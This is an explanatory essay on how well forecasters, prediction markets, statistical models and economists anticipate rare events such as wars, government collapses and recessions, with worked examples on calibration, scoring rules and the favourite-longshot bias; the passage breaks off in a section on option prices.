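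The forecasts were worse at the extremes. When volunteers were 95% sure of an answer, they were right 90% of the time, so outcomes they had given a 5% chance happened about twice as often as they predicted. When they were completely certain, an outcome they had ruled out happened 16% of the time.

About 38,600 forecasts expressed complete certainty, and roughly 6,200 of them were wrong. These errors reflect far fewer than 6,200 surprising events, because the forecasts covered only 344 questions and one unexpected result could prove hundreds of volunteers wrong. The most confident forecasts did worst when made early in a question's life, and Moore and colleagues compare making them to swinging for a home run. The project's public leaderboards may have encouraged such forecasts, because someone who wants to finish first can sometimes do better by gambling than by stating honest probabilities.

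Few of the questions concerned rare breaks, because IARPA avoided events that looked less than 10% likely. Forecasts could still fall to low probabilities as deadlines approached. For example, suppose an event has a 0.3% chance of happening on any given day. With 114 days to go, the chance that it happens before the deadline is 29%. If it still hasn't happened with a week to go, the chance is 2%. A forecaster can reach that 2% mostly by accounting for the time left, but forecasting a 2% chance over the coming year requires a judgment about how the world works. Calibration figures that pool all forecasts don't separate these two kinds of forecast.

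On the questions IARPA did ask, superforecasters needed far fewer false alarms than ordinary forecasters to catch half of the events. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Crowd Prediction Systems* that the advantage held in both prediction markets and prediction polls, which ask people for probabilities and combine the answers. One of the researchers wrote in Scientific American that polls had 10 to 20% less error than markets in an experiment on almost 300 geopolitical questions. The researcher added that about 20 questions per person were enough to start using track records to improve the forecasts. Identifying skill on 1% events takes far more questions.

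A more famous claim is that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to secret information. The comparison used an internal prediction market, and nobody knows how well its prices reflected the views of the agencies' specialists, so the claim is weaker than it sounds.

AI systems now do well on similar questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus forecasting contest in August 2026. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

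### Forecasts over decades

Before the tournament, Tetlock spent years collecting forecasts from political experts, and he published the results in 2005. According to Moore and colleagues, the experts were persistently overconfident, and people forecasting outside their own field were no less accurate than those who claimed expertise. However, the experts had no training in probability and little timely feedback.

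Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) later tested experts under more favourable conditions in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. They examined 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about things that seldom change, such as which countries have nuclear weapons and where national borders lie. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear proliferation but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts reached further ahead on subjects where expertise hadn't helped with shorter-range forecasts.

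So expertise can help with rare changes decades ahead, at least on some subjects, but using it means accepting false alarms. Suppose 40 countries could build a nuclear weapon and two of them do. A specialist who names those two and six others has found every case but raised six false alarms. Her list is useful to an inspection agency that can watch all eight.

### A million questions on four platforms

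The largest study so far was published in October 2026 in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues collected about one million resolved questions from four platforms: Polymarket and Kalshi, where people bet real money; Manifold, which uses play money; and Metaculus, which collects forecasts without betting. The questions covered twelve subjects over horizons from hours to years.

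Overall, events that the crowds put at a given percentage happened about that often. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) quotes the paper's abstract in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* and comments, "Can't beat that." But according to the abstract, the forecasts had systematic errors in some highly consequential areas, and the results don't provide certainty about individual events. An earlier version of the paper, *The knowability of the future*, made a stronger claim, suggesting that the future may be "statistically knowable" earlier and more broadly than people often assume.

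The crowds overestimated the chances of military conflict, events in international relations and technological developments, and underestimated the chances of the election events they were asked about. Because they expected too many technological developments on average, a well-known AI result that they thought unlikely is poor evidence that they generally expect too few.

One possible reason for the overestimates is that people write questions about dangers that are in the news. After an outbreak of hantavirus on a cruise ship in May 2026, Polymarket traders put the chance that the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic that year at 19%. The estimate had fallen to 5% by the time Scientific American published *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*. The earlier estimate may still have been reasonable given what people knew in May. But if traders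 regularly overreact to alarming news, the average estimate across many such markets will be too high.

Pooling questions can also hide an error. Suppose traders price 900 sports results and 100 wars at 5 cents on the dollar each. If 45 of the sports results and one of the wars happen, the overall rate is 4.6%, close to the 5% the price implies, even though the price was five times too high for wars. This matters in practice because so much of the betting is on sports. On Kalshi, sports accounted for two thirds of all trades up to the end of 2025, while politics accounted for about 3% of the markets.

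Studies of resolved questions can also err in the other direction, making forecasters seem to underestimate unlikely events. If a question asks whether something will happen by 2040, it can resolve early only if the thing happens. Suppose forecasters correctly gave each of 100 inventions a 5% chance of arriving by 2040, and two have arrived by 2030. The other 98 questions would still be open, so a researcher who looked only at resolved questions that year would find two 5% forecasts, both of which came true, and might conclude that forecasters badly underestimate new inventions.

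*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) shows that this affects real data. Only 35 of 2,018 resolved events on Metaculus had a scheduled date after the researchers collected the data, but including those 35 visibly shifted the calibration curve. The effect should be worst for unlikely events with distant deadlines, which people worried about catastrophes or technological breakthroughs most want to study.

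### The favourite-longshot bias

Racetrack bettors have long tended to pay too much for horses unlikely to win and too little for favourites. Economists call this the favourite-longshot bias, and prediction markets often show it too. When they do, a contract priced at 10 cents pays out less than 10% of the time, and one priced at 90 cents pays out more than 90% of the time.

The simplest explanation is that some people enjoy long odds. A person who buys a lottery ticket may know it is a bad investment and still like the small chance of a large prize. Others may overestimate small probabilities, so that a 1% chance feels more like 5%. Either tendency would raise the price of a long shot.

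Other traders could profit by betting against these people, but the profit may not be worth the wait. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening within a year, and its contract trades at 5 cents. A trader can buy the opposite contract for 95 cents and receive $1 if the event doesn't happen. On average she gets back 99 cents, a return of 4.2%. If she could earn 4% in a savings account, she has little reason to make the bet, and the price can stay at almost five times the true chance. If the event still had a 1% chance with only a month to go, the same bet would return 4.2% in a month, and traders should push the price down to about 1.3 cents.

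Fees make such bets less attractive, since a fee of one cent per contract would take a quarter of her expected gain of four cents. Prices on Kalshi also can't go below one cent, so they can't show whether an event has a 0.5% chance or a 0.01% chance.

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured the bias using 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. For each subject and each length of time before the market closed, Le fitted

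ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the price and P is how often the event happened. The number a picks up a general tendency to price events too high or too low. The slope b shows whether prices are too close to 50% or too far from it. If a is zero, a slope of 1 means that prices match frequencies, while a slope above 1 means that long shots cost too much.

Setting a to zero and solving for P gives

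P = pᵇ / (pᵇ + (1 − p)ᵇ)

This turns Le's slopes for Kalshi into rough estimates of how often a 10-cent contract pays out:

| Subject | Last hour | 2 days to a week before | Over a month before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Sports | 8% | 9% | 2% |
| Cryptocurrency prices | 10% | 8% | 5% |
| Finance | 11% | 9% | 7% |
| Weather | 18% | 7% | 5% |
| Entertainment | 14% | 9% | 11% |

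A 10-cent price can therefore imply very different probabilities. It suggests about a 2% chance for a political event a few days away, but 18% for a weather event in the last hour. These figures are illustrations, because they leave out the parameter a and assume that one curve fits both long shots and favourites. But a check that does not assume a curve shows the same pattern. When a contract for an event traded at 75 cents, leaving 25 cents for the alternative, the alternative happened about 11% of the time in politics and 31% in weather.

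Averaged over subjects and trade sizes, the slope rises from 0.99 in the last hour before closing to 1.32 more than a month before, which fits the explanation about tied-up money. But tied-up money can't explain why political long shots are still too expensive in the last hour, when a trader would get her money back almost immediately, or why the bias reverses for weather. A general taste for long odds doesn't easily explain the weather markets either, unless the people betting on them are unusual. Le's results are descriptive and don't identify the cause, and the most plausible reading is that the bias has several causes, which differ between markets.

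On Kalshi, the bias in political markets was greater in large trades, with a slope of 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for trades of a single contract. This is surprising because people who place large bets might be expected to know more. The difference between large and small trades was not robust on Polymarket, but political prices were biased there too, with an average slope of 1.45, compared with 1.06 for both sports and cryptocurrency.

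Le estimates that about half of the variation in the slopes is noise, after accounting for the many contracts that depend on the same event, which is reason for caution about individual cells of the table. The study also leaves out prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents, where a one-cent change would have an outsized effect on the fit, so it provides no direct evidence about events that traders price at 1 or 2 cents.

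### Why crowds and individuals err in opposite directions

The IARPA volunteers gave too little probability to outcomes they thought unlikely, while political bettors gave such outcomes too much. These findings are compatible because a market price combines many opinions. If two people give an event a 1% chance and a third gives it 28%, their average is 10%. The first two may be overconfident even though the average is too cautious. This is why the Good Judgment Project pushed its combined forecasts away from 50%.

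Superforecasters as a group may be too cautious as well. Advisor Perspectives (2026) compared them with Polymarket and found that both did poorly at the extremes. Events with forecasts below 20% almost never happened, but if those forecasts averaged 10%, one in ten should have happened. The most accurate combination gave superforecasters 60% of the weight and Polymarket 40%, and it beat either alone.

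Correcting for this caution would improve the average score, but it is risky when the crowd has missed something. Applying the slope for political markets a few days before closing turns a 10-cent price into a 2% forecast. The correction is based on the crowd's past errors and adds no information about any particular country, so it lowers the forecast for every political event at that price, including any that is about to happen.

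### Better scores without a warning

Calibration alone doesn't show that a market's forecasts are informative, so *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (Decker, 2026) compares the markets' Brier scores with those of other forecasts. The markets consistently beat every alternative except sports betting, which is itself a market. In geopolitics they beat ViEWS, a system from Uppsala University that forecasts deaths in combat. In *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026), the prediction market company Hypermind reports a skill score of 45.6% over 1,141 markets, well ahead of chance.

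Attracting more money may not make prices more accurate, at least not quickly. Decker studied Polymarket bettors, who tend to put part of their winnings from one market into other markets they already follow. If two groups of traders take opposite sides of an election that the market puts at 50%, luck largely decides which group has more money afterwards, and so which other markets receive it. Decker found that these windfalls changed neither prices nor accuracy in the short run. The prospect of a larger market could still persuade people to do better research beforehand.

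Some markets let readers monitor risks such as military strikes. According to Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything*, this is the one area where the supply of betting seems to match readers' demand for information. Researchers could use these markets to check how prices moved before a surprise, and how often they moved the same way when nothing followed.

Answering that question takes more than a better average score. Suppose a war breaks out in one of 100 countries. Beforehand, a statistical model gave every country a 5% chance, a market gave every country 1%, and an analyst gave ten countries, including the right one, 10% each and the rest zero.

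| Forecaster | Chance given to the country that had the war | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 5% | 0.0115 |
| Market | 1% | 0.0099 |
| Analyst | 10% | 0.0090 |

The market is perfectly calibrated and scores better than the model, even though it gave a lower chance of war to the country that went to war. Its score is better because it also gave lower chances to the other 99 countries. Only the analyst singled out a group of countries that included the one that went to war, yet her lead over the market is smaller than the market's lead over the model.

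## Wars and the fall of governments

In late 2021 Russia was massing troops near Ukraine, so the threat of war there was easy to see. It was harder to judge whether Vladimir Putin would use the troops or was bluffing to win concessions from NATO. He launched a full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022. Forecasters had been estimating the probability of an invasion for more than ten weeks, so the record of what they expected is unusually good.

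### Forecasts of the invasion

The public forecasting question *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2021) opened on 10 December. Its background notes mentioned a US intelligence report that Russia planned to invade with 175,000 troops as soon as early 2022. On 12 December, the crowd forecast on Metaculus was a 35% chance of an invasion in 2022.

The table shows how that forecast changed, using figures from Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) and *Ukraine Warcasting* (2022), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. It also gives the forecasts of Clay Graubard, co-founder of the forecasting site Global Guessing, as he recalled them in an interview with 80,000 Hours (2022) two months after the invasion.

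| Date | Metaculus crowd | Graubard |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December | 35% | – |
| About 1 January | – | 62% |
| 18 January | 52% | – |
| 31 January | 44% | – |
| Start of February | 49% | 88% |
| 12 February | 65% | over 90% |
| 19 February | 75% | – |
| 20 or 21 February | – | 99% |
| 22 February | 89% | – |

Metaculus describes its forecast as steadily increasing, but it fell by eight points in late January. Graubard also lowered his that month because the United States and Russia were holding serious talks about European security. He raised it again when the talks failed.

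Other forecasters were slower to expect the invasion. On Manifold, the play-money market, the price was 36% ten days before the invasion and barely reached 50% before it began. In mid-February, Vox's *What we don't know about war and peace* (2022) reported that Good Judgment's superforecasters had only just switched from expecting peace to thinking war slightly more likely than not. Alexander thought Metaculus had done better than the superforecasters, but the platforms' questions had different wording and deadlines, so he couldn't tell how much of the gap came from better forecasting.

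Giving more weight to people with good records didn't help either. According to *900 Forecasters on Whether Russia Will Invade Ukraine* (2022), the median forecast on Metaculus about a week before the invasion was 79%, while the site's weighted forecast, which favours proven forecasters, was 65%. A single question is no reason to stop weighting forecasts. Graubard's success is also a single case. He gave the invasion 1.8 times the probability that the crowd did (88% against 49%), which is mild evidence that he was the better forecaster.

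None of these people treated the invasion as a low-probability event. Even in December the crowd gave it about a one-in-three chance, though a reader might reasonably have lowered that estimate because platforms have tended to overestimate military conflict. The case therefore tests how well forecasters responded to a visible threat, not whether they could have foreseen the war before the troops arrived.

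### What moved the numbers

Most of the military evidence was ambiguous, because a convincing bluff would look like real preparation for war. Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster who in January had doubted that Russia would invade Ukraine, told 80,000 Hours that he eventually changed his mind because of details such as Russia moving blood supplies and changing its rules on conscripts. A country that is bluffing has less reason to do these things.

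Between 18 January and 22 February, the crowd's forecast of an invasion rose from 52% to 89%. In odds, that is a 7.5-fold increase, from about 1.1:1 to about 8.1:1. So the crowd behaved as if the news of those five weeks was 7.5 times as likely to appear before a real invasion as during a bluff.

That news included reports that Russia had more than 60% of its ground combat power near the border and that 34 countries had told their citizens to leave. Other signs made an invasion seem less likely. Russia said it was withdrawing some troops, financial markets partly recovered, China kept its embassy in Kyiv open, and the sanctions that Western governments were preparing no longer included cutting Russia off from the SWIFT payments system.

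American and British officials also published far more intelligence than usual. In January the British government accused Russia of planning to install the politician Yevhen Murayev as Ukraine's leader. Many people found this absurd because they considered him a nobody, as the Belarusian outlet Nasha Niva recalls. On 17 February, a week before the invasion, President Biden predicted an attack within "the next several days", according to GZERO Media's *Russia-Ukraine will they or won’t they go to war* (2022).

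Many people who heard these warnings didn't believe them. Taipei Times' *The Phone Call* (2026), a reprint of a Guardian investigation based on more than 100 interviews, describes how the US and UK learned of the Kremlin's plans in detail while other countries' intelligence services weren't convinced. *Predicting a global catastrophe*, a forum post, cites a poll taken three days before the invasion in which only 35% of Ukrainians expected it. Someone who ignored the intelligence but read Metaculus would have been better prepared.

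### Why so many experts expected peace

*TRIP Snap Poll 16 Report* (Hendrix, Macdonald and colleagues, 2022) surveyed international relations scholars at American universities between mid-December and the end of January. Of the 378 who answered the question on Ukraine, 56% expected Russia to use force there within a year, 20% did not, and 24% did not know. A separate group answered the same question about China and Taiwan, and only 11% expected force. The scholars evidently recognized that Ukraine was the more dangerous crisis.

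Common Dreams (2023) reports that specialists on Russia or Eastern Europe were only slightly more likely than the others to expect force (60% against 58%). Specialists in international security did somewhat better (62% against 51%). But Marginal Revolution's *Data on IR scholars and their views on Russia/Ukraine* (2022) points out that the question covered any new use of force, and that many people at the time expected something much smaller than a full-scale invasion.

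Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, most experts who wrote about a full-scale invasion thought it improbable. Driedger and Polianskii reviewed these forecasts in *Utility-based predictions of military escalation* (2023) and found that most relied on the same argument, that Putin would not order an invasion because the casualties, sanctions and isolation would harm Russia too much. Both researchers had believed this too.

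The experts were right about the losses an invasion would bring, but they wrongly assumed that Putin foresaw them too and would avoid a gamble. Suppose control of Ukraine is worth 100 to him, and an analyst gives an invasion a 40% chance of success and puts the losses from fighting at 60. She calculates an expected gain of 40 − 60, or −20, so she predicts peace. If Putin thinks success is 90% likely and the losses would be 30, he expects to gain 60. The analyst can be more accurate than Putin about the war and still wrongly predict what he will do.

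De Neufville made the same mistake in January, when he reasoned that an invasion made no sense and so probably wouldn't happen. Intelligence analysts call this mirror imaging, or assuming that other people see a situation as you do. He partly defended the habit, arguing that forecasting would be nearly impossible if leaders were as likely to act foolishly as sensibly. Driedger and Polianskii don't blame cost-benefit reasoning itself either. Before the invasion, there was plenty of evidence that Russia cared about the downsides of its actions and little that its leaders would misjudge them so badly.

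### The forecasts of how the war would go

The bigger surprise was that Ukraine survived. On the first day of the war, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that Kyiv would fall by 1 April as high as 90%, but the city did not fall. Volodymyr Zelensky was still president on 22 April, though Polymarket's price for that outcome had dropped as low as 12%.

Two days before the invasion, the crowd put the chance of war at 89%. If it also gave the same 10% chance that an invasion would fail to take Kyiv, then it implicitly gave the actual outcome, an invasion that failed to take the city, a chance of 0.89 × 0.10, or about 9%. A crowd can therefore forecast the start of a war well and its course very poorly.

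US intelligence made the same two judgments. General Mark Milley, the country's top military officer, privately told Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours, according to the Washington Examiner's *US officials concede errors on ‘will to fight’ in Afghanistan and Ukraine*. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, later told senators that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight and called this "a bad assessment on my part", The Independent reported.

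People who were right about whether Russia would invade Ukraine were often wrong about how the invasion would go, and vice versa. The strategist Edward Luttwak argued that Russia had too few troops to conquer Ukraine and concluded that Putin wouldn't try. Anatoly Karlin, a Russian nationalist writer, expected the invasion but thought Ukrainian resistance would collapse within a week. These errors are connected, because a person who expects an invasion to fail has a reason to think that nobody will order it.

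Underestimating Ukraine's strength also had consequences before the war. O'Brien argues in *The Russia-Ukraine War*, a report for the think tank CSIS, that some analysts had opposed military aid for years because they thought Ukraine would lose too quickly for the aid to matter.

Forecasters did correct themselves. Their estimate of the chance that Kyiv would fall by 1 April dropped from 69% at the end of February to 14% on 14 March and 2% a week later, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022). Part of the drop was due to there being less time left. If the daily risk had stayed the same, two weeks would have lowered the estimate from 69% to about 48%. The rest came from learning that the Russian army was weaker than people had thought.

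Forecasters may still have updated too slowly. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022) notes that the forecasts drifted in the same direction day after day. A forecaster who expects to say 50% next week should say 50% now, so a long run of small moves in one direction, beyond what the passage of time explains, suggests that people were reluctant to change their forecasts. The forecast that at least three of six big cities would fall by June moved even more slowly, from 53% on 21 March to 5% four weeks later.

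### The fall of Kabul

Six months before the invasion, American agencies had made the opposite mistake in Afghanistan. Senator Angus King reminded intelligence chiefs that they had expected the Afghan army to hold out for up to a year (South China Morning Post, *US spy chiefs defend Russia-Ukraine intelligence, say China even tougher*), but Kabul fell within days.

They had overestimated the Afghan army and underestimated the Ukrainian one, so shifting every forecast in the same direction wouldn't have helped. The fall of Kabul may even have misled people about Ukraine. The commentator Richard Hanania, who put the chance of an invasion at 65% in early February when Metaculus was at 49%, admitted that he had expected the weaker side to collapse in Ukraine as it had in Kabul.

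An army's will to fight is hard to measure partly because each soldier's decision depends on what the others do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described the problem in 1978 using a crowd on the edge of a riot, but it also applies to desertion. Suppose that in a unit of 100 soldiers, one will flee whatever happens, the next will flee if he sees one other go, the next if he sees two, and so on up to 99. The whole unit dissolves. If the soldier who would have followed the first deserter instead waits until he sees two, only the first soldier leaves, even though an analyst who interviewed both units would find them almost identical.

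### Bets that may have rested on secrets

Some people know about a political shock beforehand, and a prediction market lets them profit from it. On 3 January 2026, US special forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Just before the secret operation, someone bet $32,000 that he would be captured, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. Nobody has established who placed the bet, and the bettor may have been lucky.

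The price record is clearer for the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize, which went to María Corina Machado, a leader of the opposition to Maduro. Twelve hours before the announcement, a large bet on Polymarket raised her chance of winning from 4% to 73%. Observers suspected a leak, but an account that claimed to have interviewed the bettor gave a story that fits better with someone finding a draft of the announcement in a non-public part of the Nobel website.

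A move from 4% to 73% multiplies the odds by about 65. Observers couldn't tell from the price alone whether the buyer knew something or was a rich gambler. Even if the price rose because of a leak, it gave only half a day's notice. Insiders who know months ahead, including people at AI companies with unreleased results, may never bet.

Prices can also follow false evidence. Polymarket used maps from the Institute for the Study of War to settle bets on whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad, a small Ukrainian town. Traders had almost ruled out a capture until the institute's map briefly showed the town as captured. Polymarket paid out on a capture that hadn't happened, and the institute said the change to its map was unauthorised.

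Prediction markets can be useful even without a leak. Asterisk recounts that when Donald Trump said in June 2025 that he was considering a strike on Iran's nuclear programme, many Middle East experts dismissed the idea. But markets put the chance of strikes that week at 58%, and American bombers were already on their way. However, Asterisk found that markets are better at monitoring known dangers than at detecting new ones, because a story has to be big before it attracts enough traders.

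### Statistical warning models

A statistical model can cover every country, including those that nobody is watching, but it is hard to find enough past cases to build one. Vox points out that the United States has more than 900 monthly inflation figures, while there have been only three or four wars between great powers since 1900. Civil wars and collapses of government are more common, so most models focus on them.

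The Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research group, produced the best-known model for forecasting political instability. Jack Goldstone and colleagues published it in 2010 in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*. They compared countries that were about to suffer a civil war or a collapse of democracy with countries that stayed stable. The model used only four variables: the type of government, infant mortality, conflict in neighbouring countries and official discrimination against minorities. It classified over 80% of cases correctly two years ahead.

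The type of government mattered most. Partial democracies split between rival factions were at the greatest risk, while full democracies and full autocracies were safer. This finding was new, because earlier models had usually treated democracy as a single scale from low to high.

An accuracy of 80% sounds like a reliable alarm, but most country-years (one country observed for one year) are quiet. Suppose instability begins in 1% of them, and a model catches 80% of these onsets and correctly clears 80% of the quiet years. Over 10,000 country-years the results would be:

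| Model's output | Onset | No onset | Total | Share with an onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 80 | 1,980 | 2,060 | 3.9% |
| No warning | 20 | 7,920 | 7,940 | 0.25% |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 1% |

About 96% of the model's warnings are false alarms. In a world of 160 countries, it would flag 33 each year, and one or two of those would have an onset. For half of its warnings to be right while it still caught 80% of onsets, it would have to correctly predict no onset in 99.2% of the years without one, instead of 80%.

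The model sorts countries well by risk, since an onset is about 15 times as likely after a warning as without one. But a warning doesn't mean that an onset is probable in that country. The model uses infant mortality and the type of government, which change slowly, so a country may stay on the warning list for decades before an onset.

### The Arab uprisings and the problem of new conflicts

In late 2010 and 2011, uprisings spread through Tunisia, Egypt, Libya, Syria and other Arab countries. These countries were autocracies, which the Task Force model had rated as less prone to instability than divided partial democracies.

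In *The Future Is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth, Hendrix and Moyer later tested the model on different periods. It performed best from 1995 to 2004, the years its creators had used to check it, and relatively poorly afterwards. The Arab uprisings did not fully explain the decline. Models of nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict had similar trouble, so the causes of instability had probably changed.

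A model can also look good without being able to predict wars in peaceful countries, because the best predictor of a conflict is a recent conflict in the same country. Suppose 20 countries have had fighting in the past ten years and each has a 20% chance of a new outbreak, while the other 140 each have a 0.5% chance. A rule that flags only the 20 would catch 85% of outbreaks and correctly clear 90% of quiet cases. It would beat the 80% model above on both counts, but it would miss every outbreak in the other 140 countries.

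Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call forecasting these new outbreaks the "hard problem" of conflict prediction. They used a computer to sort more than four million newspaper articles into topics, then estimated each country's risk from changes in those topics. News changes faster than infant mortality, so it can provide information about timing that the Task Force's variables lack. But outbreaks in peaceful countries are so rare that even a useful signal produces many false alarms.

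The ViEWS team at Uppsala has run public competitions on forecasting conflict. In the first, research teams forecast changes in violence in Africa from October 2020 to March 2021, and a combination of their models did better than the average individual model. In a later challenge, entrants forecast the full range of possible death tolls in each country for each month from July 2024 to June 2025. The organisers compared entries with simple baselines, including a forecast that the coming months would resemble the past twelve.

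Like other no-change rules, that baseline is hard to beat on average, but it can't predict a new war because, after twelve months without deaths, it assigns zero probability to a death.

The continuous ranked probability score, where lower is better, barely penalizes forecasters for ignoring the chance of a sudden war. Suppose a peaceful country has a 1% chance each month of a war that kills 1,000 people. One forecaster always predicts zero deaths, and another correctly gives the war a 1% chance. The first scores 0 in each quiet month and 1,000 in the month of the war, while the second scores 0.1 and 980.1. If one month in 100 brings war, their averages are 10.0 and 9.9. A team that always predicted zero deaths could work for years to estimate the risk of war as well as anyone can, and its score would improve by only 1%.

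### When a weak warning is worth acting on

A warning with a 4% chance of being right can still be worth acting on if the response is cheap compared with the harm it prevents. If p is the chance of an onset, L the harm it would do, e the share of that harm a response would prevent and C the cost of the response, then acting pays when

p × e × L > C

Suppose a civil war would do $10 billion of harm, and spending $10 million on mediation and emergency supplies would prevent 5% of it, or $500 million. On average, the spending saves more than it costs if the chance of war is above 2%. That chance is 3.9% when the model gives a warning and 0.25% when it doesn't, so a government should act only after a warning.

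| Policy in a world of 160 countries | Cost per year | Harm prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act nowhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act everywhere | $1,600 million | $800 million | −$800 million |
| Act on the 33 warnings | $330 million | $640 million | $310 million |

The policy saves more money than it costs even though 96% of the warnings are wrong. If the response cost $1 million instead, it would be worth taking even in countries with an all-clear, so the model would be unnecessary. If it cost $100 million, the chance of war would have to exceed 20%, and the model's warnings would never justify it. A warning system helps only when the break-even chance of war lies between the chance after an all-clear and the chance after an alarm.

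The figure for e is the least certain because nobody can observe a war that mediation prevented. Successful prevention also makes a model look less accurate, because its warning about a country that was heading for war but avoided it counts as a false alarm.

A weak warning can also help analysts judge how seriously to take later news. If signals as strong as those that moved the Metaculus forecast between mid-January and late February 2022 appeared in a country the model had flagged, they would multiply the odds of war by 7.5. That would raise the probability from 3.9% to about 23%, enough to justify the $100 million response. In a country given an all-clear, the same signals would raise it from 0.25% to only about 2%.

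That calculation assumes that the signals contain information the model lacks, and that someone is willing to combine the two. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of the research, describes two studies in which experts adjusted a model's predictions. An equal average of the model's and the expert's predictions was more accurate than either alone. In another experiment, forecasters with national security experience were more likely than others to ignore advice from an algorithm, and they ended up less accurate.

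## Recessions, financial crises and market crashes

Recessions are much more common than civil wars, and economists publish growth forecasts for dozens of countries every month, so their record is easier to check. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compares forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. It counts a recession as any calendar year in which a country's output fell, which happened in 153 of 1,306 country-years, or 12%.

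### Economists' record on recessions

The table shows how the consensus, meaning the average forecast of private-sector economists, changed as each recession approached.

| Date of forecast | Recessions foreseen (of 153) | False alarms | Share of recession forecasts that were right | Average error in recession years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 38% | 5.9 points too high |
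| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 44% | 4.8 points too high |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 76% | 2.0 points too high |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 78% | 0.4 points too high |

In January 2008 the consensus was that the US economy would grow by about 3% in 2009, but it shrank by 2.8%. In 35 of 153 recessions, economists still expected growth in October of the recession year. Forecasts by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) were just as late, missing 147 recessions in the spring of the year before.

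Foreseeing five recessions out of 153 sounds worse than it is, because a growth forecast is a single number. Suppose an economist sees a 70% chance that output will grow by 3% and a 30% chance that it will shrink by 2%. Her average forecast is growth of 1.5%, so if output did shrink, she would appear in the table as having missed the recession, despite having given it a 30% chance.

In the spring before a recession year, the average growth forecast was almost the same as for any other year, at about 3% for advanced economies and 4.5% for emerging ones. If economists had noticed a raised risk, their forecasts should have been at least somewhat lower. Forecasts began to drop only around the middle of that year.

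The record improved slightly over time. Spring consensus forecasts predicted none of the 70 recessions before 2008 and five of the 83 from 2008 onwards. But 40 of the 153 recessions happened in 2009, so the sample contains far fewer than 153 separate tests.

The IMF did worse in a later count of its forecasts since 1988 (BNN Bloomberg, 2019). It had forecast fewer than a quarter of downturns by the spring of the year in which they occurred, compared with just over half in An and colleagues' data. The difference is probably because the later count included very small economies such as Nauru. Brigden, the economist who did the count, said that the IMF had never forecast a recession in a developed economy more than a few months ahead.

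### Why they missed them

Economists may have lacked the information to predict recessions. Data arrive late, models may be unable to produce large swings, and some recessions follow shocks that nobody could foresee. BNP Paribas adds that spending becomes harder to predict from its usual causes during a recession, as confidence falls and credit becomes harder to get.

An and colleagues tested part of this explanation by leaving out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis. Forecasts of the remaining recessions were about as bad, so such unforeseeable crises can't be the main reason for the poor forecasts.

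They also found that economists underestimated booms, which they took as modest evidence that the problem was information rather than incentives. An economist who fears being embarrassed by a false recession call has no similar reason to underestimate a boom. But any sensible forecast will be too low on average in years picked because growth turned out to be unusually high. The errors late in the year are harder to explain this way, because forecasts made in December of a boom year were still about 1.5 points too low, when most of the year's growth had already happened.

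Incentives could still matter if a false alarm hurts an economist's reputation more than a correct warning helps it. In forecasts made the spring before, the consensus missed 148 recessions and raised only eight false alarms. This fits that explanation, but it also fits honest forecasting, because the economist in the example above had no bad incentives and still forecast growth. The IMF and private forecasters work under different pressures, yet the correlation between their errors was above 0.9. They may use the same data and models, or watch each other. Denrell and Fang found that economists who correctly predicted extreme outcomes often had poor overall records, so breaking with the consensus isn't in itself a sign of skill.

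A third possibility is that people update too slowly. The economist William Nordhaus argued in 1987 that "we break the good or bad news to ourselves slowly". As with the forecasts for Kyiv, revisions tended to continue in the same direction. When the consensus fell by one point between October and April, it fell by another 0.35 points on average by the following October. For the IMF's forecasts, the further fall averaged 0.21 points.

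Slow updating is too small an effect to explain the early misses. In the October before a recession year, the consensus forecast was 4.8 points too high, even though forecasters had cut it by about one point since April. If the same pattern held then, correcting for slow updating would have lowered the forecast by only another 0.35 points. In recession years themselves, An and colleagues found no clear sign of slow updating. Missing information is therefore the most plausible main cause, although their study doesn't settle the question.

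### What option prices imply about a crash

Option prices can be converted directly into probabilities, whereas readers have to guess the probabilities behind growth forecasts. A put option gives its owner the right to sell something at a fixed price, called the strike price, so it works as insurance against a fall. If a share index stands at 100, a six-month put with a strike price of 80 is "deep out of the money", meaning it will expire worthless unless the index falls by more than a fifth.

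If that put costs $1.00 and one with a strike price of 79 costs $0.94, a trader can buy the first and sell the second for a net cost of $0.06. She receives $1 if the index ends at 79 or below, and nothing if it ends at 80 or above. This is in effect a prediction market contract on a 20% fall, and its price suggests a probability of about 6%. Repeating this with other strike prices gives a probability for a fall of any size.

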